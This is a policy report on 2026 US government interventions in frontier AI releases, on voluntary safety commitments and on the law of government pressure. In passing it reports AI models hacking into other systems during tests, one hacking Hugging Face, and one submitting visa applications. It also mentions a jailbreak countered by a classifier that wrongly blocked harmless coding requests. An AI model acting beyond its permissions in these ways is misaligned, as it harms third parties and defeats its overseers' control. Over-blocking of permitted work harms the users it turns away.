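Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these went to an older, weaker model instead. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

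The June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Commerce set no criteria for determining a breach and offered no hearing or appeal.

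In its own announcement, Anthropic promised much more. It would give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for official testing, share threat reports before publishing them, and join what became Gold Eagle two weeks later. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which items, if any, officials had demanded. But the list includes nearly all the exchanges that the executive order treats as voluntary, and Anthropic offered them in the same announcement in which it said its models were coming back.

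### OpenAI's limited preview

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The request to limit the release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

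On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, says the company limited access at the government's request. It calls the arrangement a "short-term step" and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who need them. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

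About 20 organisations had access at first, according to the law firm Steptoe, and others could not apply. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names with the government and received feedback on them (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

Officials' stated concern was hacking. The source who spoke to Axios said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that officials wanted time for intelligence agencies to spot threats before hostile users got the model. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the highest risk level in the company's safety policy. But OpenAI admitted that such tests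 can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

CAISI did more testing over the next week and a half, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on Thursday. A White House official objected to that description, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models and how widely.

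That statement is hard to reconcile with what others said. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A week earlier, Lutnick had written in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick's wording is easier to explain, since Fable was under a licence requirement. OpenAI's case is the better test of the official's claim, because a company that holds back a product until officials say yes is waiting for permission, even if the law would have let it go ahead.

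OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In an interview that day, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer. He thought government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and guessed that the next release would go much more smoothly.

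Even a thirteen-day delay can matter commercially. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back the cost of a model in the few months before rivals match it, and that each week of delay cuts into that period. Companies building $100 billion data centres are also counting on customers around the world rather than 100 government-approved firms.

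### How voluntary each episode was

The four questions from the start of the report were whether a company can refuse without penalty, whether there is a published rule, whether anyone can challenge a decision, and whether the arrangement ends.

Anthropic's case comes closest to showing what happens when a company refuses a request from officials. Anthropic did not take the model down when officials asked, and it received a binding order the same day. Its side insists that it never refused to fix anything and only wanted to know what the problem was. OpenAI did what officials asked, and nobody is publicly known to have threatened it.

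Kessler's testimony in July is the best evidence of what would happen to a developer that refused. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. The official in charge of export controls was telling Congress that he might use them to back up a process that the order calls voluntary. The order's no-licensing clause does not prevent that use of export controls. His remark is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decision in June, since he made it after GPT-5.6 was on sale.

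Neither company had a published rule to follow. Export regulations are public, but nobody reading them on 11 June could have predicted that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a worldwide ban. Even the letter to Anthropic was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. For OpenAI, the closest thing to a standard was an anonymous source's phrase, "Mythos-like".

Anthropic was arguably in a better position than OpenAI to challenge the government, because a court can review a signed letter that cites a statute. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. House members from both parties were also able to question the order directly, and did so in a letter to Lutnick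 on 18 June that called it a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). OpenAI received a request, which it could decline in theory but could hardly appeal. A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 and was not among the 20 had even less basis for a challenge.

Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but Anthropic's commitments and Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls have no public end date. OpenAI has no publicly known conditions of this kind.

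### Whether the controls on Anthropic influenced OpenAI

The Center for American Progress thinks it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That must be right, because everyone in the industry did. It is less clear whether OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-5.6 on schedule.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it accepted the limited preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". An open launch that day would have given everyone access at once, so this reason only makes sense if OpenAI expected an open launch to go wrong. It may have feared an export-control letter of its own, or something milder, such as a long dispute with officials whose cooperation it needed for the next model.

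There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI was already showing officials the model before 12 June. In the spring, before anyone had used export controls this way, it had also limited an earlier hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a selected group. OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's, though a company negotiating with the government would probably say that in any case.

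Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave officials advance notice, so notice alone probably does not explain why OpenAI was treated more gently. Government testers had also worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before its launch. OpenAI staff could have concluded from Anthropic's experience that testing was not enough and that it was safer to wait for explicit approval.

Nobody has published what Lutnick said to Altman on 24 June, or whether anyone mentioned export controls. It is also unclear when officials first asked for a limited release. If they asked in early June and OpenAI agreed then, the Anthropic episode cannot have caused the decision. The case for indirect pressure would be much stronger if officials asked only in the week of the launch. Based on what is known, the controls very likely made refusal less attractive to OpenAI, but there is no proof that they were the deciding factor.

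The government's motive towards Anthropic is uncertain as well. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Ball, quoted by Steptoe, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality differences made the clash worse, and that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, was instrumental in repairing relations. Lutnick addressed the letter lifting the controls to Brown rather than Amodei. By September, Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side". The phrase is uncomfortable because Lutnick decides whether a company's product is a security risk, and a company's good relations with the cabinet do not make its model safer.

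The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that the government's treatment of Anthropic was not only the result of a grudge. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon when Anthropic fell out with it, yet officials still held up OpenAI's flagship model. Personal relations may better explain why officials made a request to OpenAI before launch but demanded a recall from Anthropic under threat of prosecution.

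### Licensing, improvisation or a security response

Critics on both the left and the right call this de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. A 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation says the executive order itself was "de facto involuntary licensing" from the day Trump signed it, and that the events of June confirmed this.

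GPT-5.6 fits the term well, since OpenAI had a finished product, wanted to sell it, and waited for officials. Fable 5 fits less well. Foreigners lost access because of a real licence requirement, whether or not it was lawful, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Officials also acted after the launch, which made their intervention closer to a product recall than to a licence.

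Two cases in one month hardly amount to a system. In June, Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems a more accurate account of what officials were doing at the time. Officials also disagreed about who was in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Licensing would at least give developers a formal way to apply. Improvisation can be worse for them because they cannot know in advance what will satisfy the government.

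Improvised decisions can turn into a system. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the controls on Anthropic were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The administration says it faced a real danger and dealt with it. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or Lutnick may have given more weight to someone else's view.

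Some of the administration's critics accept part of its case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. There is wide agreement that officials should sometimes be able to stop a model, but critics and the administration disagree about who should decide, on what evidence and under what rules.

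The security case for government intervention looks stronger for GPT-5.6 than for Fable 5. Officials reviewed a powerful new model before its public release, took less than two weeks, and let some organisations use it in the meantime, which is roughly the process set out in the executive order. With Fable, they withdrew a product already in use because of a technique that reportedly produced only results available from other models on the market. If the danger was as great as the withdrawal implied, it's hard to see why those other models stayed available.

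### Releases since August

It is hard to judge from the launches that followed the August framework whether approval became routine. OpenAI started releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes another gradual launch, but that alone is little evidence of the government's role, because developers also stage releases for their own reasons. In July, for example, OpenAI planned to limit an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers until it had more computing capacity.

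The November launches were more open. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable was available to all users, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to the company for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). When Mythos 5 returned in late June, Anthropic could supply it only to organisations on Lutnick's list. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol simultaneously in its ChatGPT Work and Codex products and to outside developers.

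Neither launch therefore began like GPT-5.6's, with access limited to 20 approved customers. Officials may have relaxed once the shock of Mythos had passed, or the review may have moved to the weeks before a launch, out of public view. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for Anthropic, which had promised in June to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

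If that is what happened, the June delays ended because companies learned to build government review into their schedules. This could be harmless if a developer submits a model, gets useful comments and launches on the date it had always planned. But a developer might also finish a model in September and hold it until November because officials had not yet agreed to the release. Both cases would look the same on launch day, and distinguishing them would require knowing when officials received each model and when they responded.

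## What became of earlier voluntary rules, and the 2026 Joint Commitment

By autumn 2026 some developers seemed to treat government review as a normal part of preparing a launch, though no law required it. Voluntary arrangements like this have a longer history in American cybersecurity. Some became compulsory and others faded, and nobody has a reliable count of how often each happens. The three cases below all ended in binding rules, so they can't show what is typical, but they show who made each rule binding and what power they used.

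### Three cybersecurity rules that became binding

The best-known case began in 2012, when the Senate blocked a bill on the security of critical infrastructure. President Obama responded in February 2013 with Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to write a voluntary framework with industry. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The framework sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and let each organisation decide how much to do under each.

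In May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required every federal agency to use the NIST framework. The order did not bind private companies, but regulators were already drawing on the framework. In 2015, federal bank examiners had issued a self-assessment tool that they matched to it, and when they announced the tool's retirement in 2024, they pointed banks to the framework as one alternative. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives a company a defence in some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme follows the framework or a similar standard. Most private companies can still legally ignore the framework, though they may have to explain that choice to an examiner or a judge.

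Congress had foreseen part of the problem. A December 2014 law bars any government from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate those companies. The 2015 Sharing Act has a similar limit on use. The 2014 law protects what companies told NIST, but regulators can still adopt the finished framework.

Pipeline security changed much more abruptly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security, and for about ten years it relied on voluntary guidelines. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that criminals had locked its business computers. The company shut down the pipeline for several days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. It had earlier put off a voluntary TSA security review.

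Three weeks after the attack, TSA ordered the owners of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second order in July required specific protections. TSA could act quickly because a 2001 law let it issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation. But the speed had drawbacks. TSA kept the text of the July order from the public, and operators complained that some of its measures did not suit industrial equipment. In 2022 the agency rewrote the order to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them.

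The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors were never purely voluntary. From the end of 2017, its contracts required suppliers that handled sensitive unclassified information to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements, but the department mostly took their word that they complied. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections. The Pentagon then designed a certification scheme and began writing it into contracts on 10 November 2025. Most suppliers could assess themselves at first. Certification by an outside assessor was due to become a condition of many contracts a year later, almost nine years after the original requirement took effect.

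Even self-attestation had some force, because a false statement to a government customer can lead to a fraud claim. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

### How voluntary rules harden

In none of these cases did Congress pass a new statute to make the voluntary text compulsory. Officials used powers they already had.

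The Pentagon used its purchasing power. A government customer can write a standard into its contracts, and companies that want those contracts have to comply. The standard applies only to companies that sell to the government, but a supplier that has to reorganise its security for one large customer will often keep the new arrangement for its other customers.

A less visible way for regulators to make a voluntary rule mandatory in practice is to refer to it. If an examiner asks a bank every year whether it follows the NIST framework, the bank will probably adopt the framework, even though the examiner never ordered it to. The same could happen with Gold Eagle if bank supervisors start asking about it.

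Courts can have a similar effect through negligence law, which requires companies to take reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs' owner argued that few tug companies supplied radios, but the appeals court still held it responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new equipment. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. Once most companies in an industry follow a voluntary rule, a company that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

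A crisis mainly affects when the government acts. Colonial's shutdown gave TSA the political support to do in three weeks what it had not done in a decade, but TSA also had a statute that allowed it. Without that statute, officials would have had to wait for Congress or find a power meant for something else.

These routes differ in how well they protect companies. The Pentagon published its certification rules in draft and took comments, and a supplier that thought them unlawful could sue. TSA did not consult first, but its orders were signed documents with a legal basis and an expiry date. A bank whose examiner keeps mentioning the framework has much less to challenge. People who worry about informal governance therefore have more reason to fear expectations that become binding in practice without a rule than voluntary standards that become ordinary regulations.

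### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies can also fail to keep voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline by three months and faced no official penalty. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

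The most systematic evidence concerns the commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including outside testing, protection of model weights and sharing information on risks. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

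Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in documents the company had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76 percent). The whole team settled the rest.

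The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the promises better.

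All 16 companies got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies. Only two (12.5 percent), OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing information with government, based on their 2024 testing agreements.

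A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from proof that a company broke its promise. The gap matters most for information sharing and for the security of model weights, where a company may have good reasons to stay quiet and sometimes can't disclose what it gave the government. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security. (The abstract gives the average on this promise as 17 percent and the results section as 22.9. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot reach 21 percent.)

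Some scores are also too generous. A company that made no audio or image models could get full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images. Every company reported on what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this anyway, since it advertises the product. The study cannot show how much signing changed any company's behavior.

The figure for sharing with government is now out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so at least four of the sixteen companies would now meet the study's criterion. xAI also signed, but the study did not score it. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview and the government's interest in it influenced these agreements more than the 2023 commitments did. The higher score would overstate the public benefit, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June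 to stop publishing its assessments.

The seven companies' 2023 promises were never formally withdrawn, even though Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The federal regulations that were supposed to replace those promises were never issued. The 2023 pledge therefore still formally applies to the companies, though officials rarely mention it. In September 2026, four of the seven signed another pledge.

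### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

Reports use two names for what is almost certainly the same new pledge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The date, the White House meeting and the six companies are the same in both accounts, and reports under either name describe the same controls, audits and board committees.

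Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers:

1. Each company adopts controls on its frontier models. These should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and should keep it from hacking into systems without permission.
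2. People inside the company monitor the models and have enough authority to act on what they find.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors reviews the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Joint Commitment or had promised to. The commitment says it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", but it contains no penalties and originally had no timetable.

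Trump called the pledge "morally binding", a phrase with no legal effect. A company that broke the pledge would mainly risk embarrassment, but it would also disappoint a president whose Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier. That gives companies a reason to keep the pledge even without a penalty clause.

Even so, officials did not impose the Joint Commitment. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports from Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated a draft. The idea grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

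The companies had their own reasons to want the pact. Their models had recently broken into other companies' systems during tests, and the public was increasingly anxious about AI. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed. The companies probably preferred a one-page promise they had helped write to most of the alternatives.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. Neither company is publicly known to have suffered for not signing. This suggests that companies could refuse, but the evidence is weak because Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and officials were less worried about either company's own models than about Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

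### From a one-page pledge to deadlines

Officials began adding to the arrangement within days. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On the day of the signing, Trump had left the FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

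The task force's first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated".

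None of the four points in the Joint Commitment requires reporting incidents to the government. Yet two weeks after the signing, officials were using a regulator's language to demand such reports. Their warning cited no law requiring the reports or penalty for withholding them.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

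Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Joint Commitment. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is building the system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that file these reports may not have immunity from lawsuits. The 2015 Sharing Act normally gives immunity only to companies that use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, and a report that a model misbehaved in a test may not contain the cyber threat indicators the Act covers.

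The deadlines followed on 3 December, after the task force had met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes them from a White House statement:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
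| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, but they are now much easier to check. For example, it is easier to establish whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 than whether it has "robust internal controls". Wang and colleagues found that vagueness was one of the main faults of the 2023 commitments, and it caused many of their disagreements over scores.

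The timetable is weaker on the audit, since it sets no date for the auditor to finish. Companies also have to hire the auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards. Each company will write its own standards, so it could set easy ones and pass. The wording on the board committee is also loose, because a company that "aims" to hold a meeting has met the commitment even if the meeting never happens.

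The study also recommended fitting promises to each company's business and making them publicly verifiable. All six companies agreed to the same steps, although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. They agreed to announce a roadmap, but the five deadlines do not require anyone to publish what the auditors find. Outsiders will be able to see in January who announced a roadmap, but they may not learn whether the controls work.

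### Which routes are already open to it

Purchasing rules are the easiest way for the administration to make the Joint Commitment binding. In June Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and a contracting officer could require every supplier of those models to prove it had passed an external audit. The Pentagon has spent years building a similar requirement for its other contractors, and one of its undersecretaries is a vice chair of the task force. A rule that applies to the whole company rather than one product would also affect far more than government sales, because a developer can't have an auditor for its military customers only. No agency is publicly known to have written the Joint Commitment into a contract.

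No federal agency regulates frontier AI as such, so regulators have narrower grounds for acting, but the FTC may be able to enforce some promises. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and for more than two decades the agency has brought cases against companies that broke their own published promises about privacy and security. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could use the same law. A missed deadline would be a harder case because the White House published the dates, and a company could argue that it had made no claim about them to its customers.

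Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting on the deadlines. He can help set expectations and later decide whether to pursue a company for misleading the public about them. He may never do so, but companies' lawyers will have noticed that he could.

Courts could start using the Joint Commitment without any decision by the administration. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network in 2027 and its developer never hired an auditor. The hospital's lawyers would show the court that six leading companies had agreed to hire one by the end of 2026. If the developer had signed, they could add that it had broken its promise. If it had not signed, as with Microsoft or Amazon, they could still argue that outside audits had become normal practice in the industry. Six companies' promises are weaker evidence of that, however, than several years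 of audits would be.

OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The suit will be a poor test of the argument, because the incident came before the Joint Commitment and the plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime statute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act offers another way to enforce the commitments. The Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a company writes the new controls or the outside audit into its framework, that promise becomes enforceable in California, though it remains voluntary under federal law. This may tempt companies to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

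The law also shows that a voluntary AI rule can become a statute. In Seoul, xAI and the others promised to publish a safety framework, and less than two years later California required it.

The government's response to an AI crisis would probably be less orderly than its response was for pipelines. TSA had a law written for security emergencies, but no statute clearly allows the White House to demand audits of AI models, so it would have to ask Congress or improvise. In June it improvised with export controls, and Anthropic complied even though their legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's promises in the letter that lifted those controls were already closer to binding than anything in the Joint Commitment, because breaking them could bring back the licence requirement.

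### A stopgap or a first draft

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, has published a qualified welcome of the Joint Commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but adds that other questions about governing the technology remain unanswered.

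The best argument for optimism about the Joint Commitment is its speed. Companies agreed to external audits within about a week of Zuckerberg's first conversation, while Congress remained deadlocked. Nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, and six companies trying different methods might learn more than they would under a rule that fixed one method too early. The NIST framework benefited from this kind of flexibility. But NIST wrote it over a year of public workshops, whereas the Joint Commitment circulated among executives and officials for a few days.

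The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, from early September, is about Executive Order 14409, but its argument applies at least as well to the pledge that followed. It accepts that "soft law" (voluntary frameworks and codes of conduct) is quick to write and lets companies help make the rules that will govern them. But soft law was never meant to be permanent, and the article warns that treating it that way could produce ten years of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability.

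The 2023 commitments are good evidence for that warning. They were supposed to last until regulation arrived, but three years later the White House was collecting promises again. The cybersecurity cases give less support to the view that soft law should lead to a statute, because officials there got binding rules without passing a new law. They could also make the Joint Commitment binding through contracts, FTC cases or another export-control letter. Some of these would give companies a published text and a chance to object, but others would leave them unsure what the rules require. That uncertainty is a better argument for a statute than the claim that voluntary rules never become binding.

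Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, is more sceptical of the whole approach. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harms. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing".

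What becomes of the Joint Commitment depends largely on whether its signatories wanted to prepare for legislation or avoid it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the document was "a start". On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to stifle the technology. Johnson said that technological change had overtaken the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation and that consensus was "elusive". The sentence about turning the four steps into law gives no date, and the task force did not add one when it set its deadlines in December.

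## What the law says about government pressure on companies

No statute backs the December deadlines, and none backed most of the requests that officials made to AI developers in 2026. That doesn't by itself make the deadlines or requests unlawful. Jawboning is government pressure on a private party to do what the government has not ordered, or could not lawfully order, and much of it is legal. Officials may argue with companies, criticise them and ask for favours. The main test for when such pressure becomes unlawful comes from cases about speech.

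### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban books. It wrote to distributors, listing titles it thought objectionable for readers under 18, thanking them in advance for cooperating, and reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done about the listed titles. One distributor stopped selling the books and returned its unsold copies.

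Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The distributor could legally have ignored the letters, but the justices reasoned that people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, notes that the officials' lack of formal power to censor made no difference.

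*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. Her department was investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. After a school shooting in February 2018, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations.

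An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit because none of these actions was clearly unlawful on its own, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024). The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, that the complaint as a whole plausibly alleged that Vullo "threatened to wield her power against those refusing to aid her campaign". The justices assumed, without deciding, that the allegations were true. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

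*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) involved the facts most similar to the contacts between AI developers and government. Two states and five social media users sued the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the FBI and CISA over their dealings with social media platforms. CISA had mainly forwarded reports of false claims about voting that state and local election officials had sent it. The platforms decided what to do with the posts.

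The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether anyone had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs had to show that a particular official's pressure had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that officials could learn from the two 2024 cases that a subtle enough campaign might escape review.

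### Applying the test to a delayed model

Under *Vullo*, a plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that several appeals courts weigh four factors, none of them decisive, to distinguish persuasion from coercion. The table applies these factors to the request that OpenAI limit its release of GPT-5.6.

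| Factor | Vullo and the insurers | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Allegedly offered leniency in a private meeting | OpenAI called it a request; the wording is not public |
| Regulatory authority | Regulated the insurers and could fine them | Two White House offices asked; the Commerce Department had just used export controls on a rival |
| Whether the recipient perceived a threat | Several insurers cut ties with the NRA | OpenAI complied, but described the preview as voluntary |
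| Reference to consequences | Allegedly linked enforcement to cutting ties | None is publicly known |

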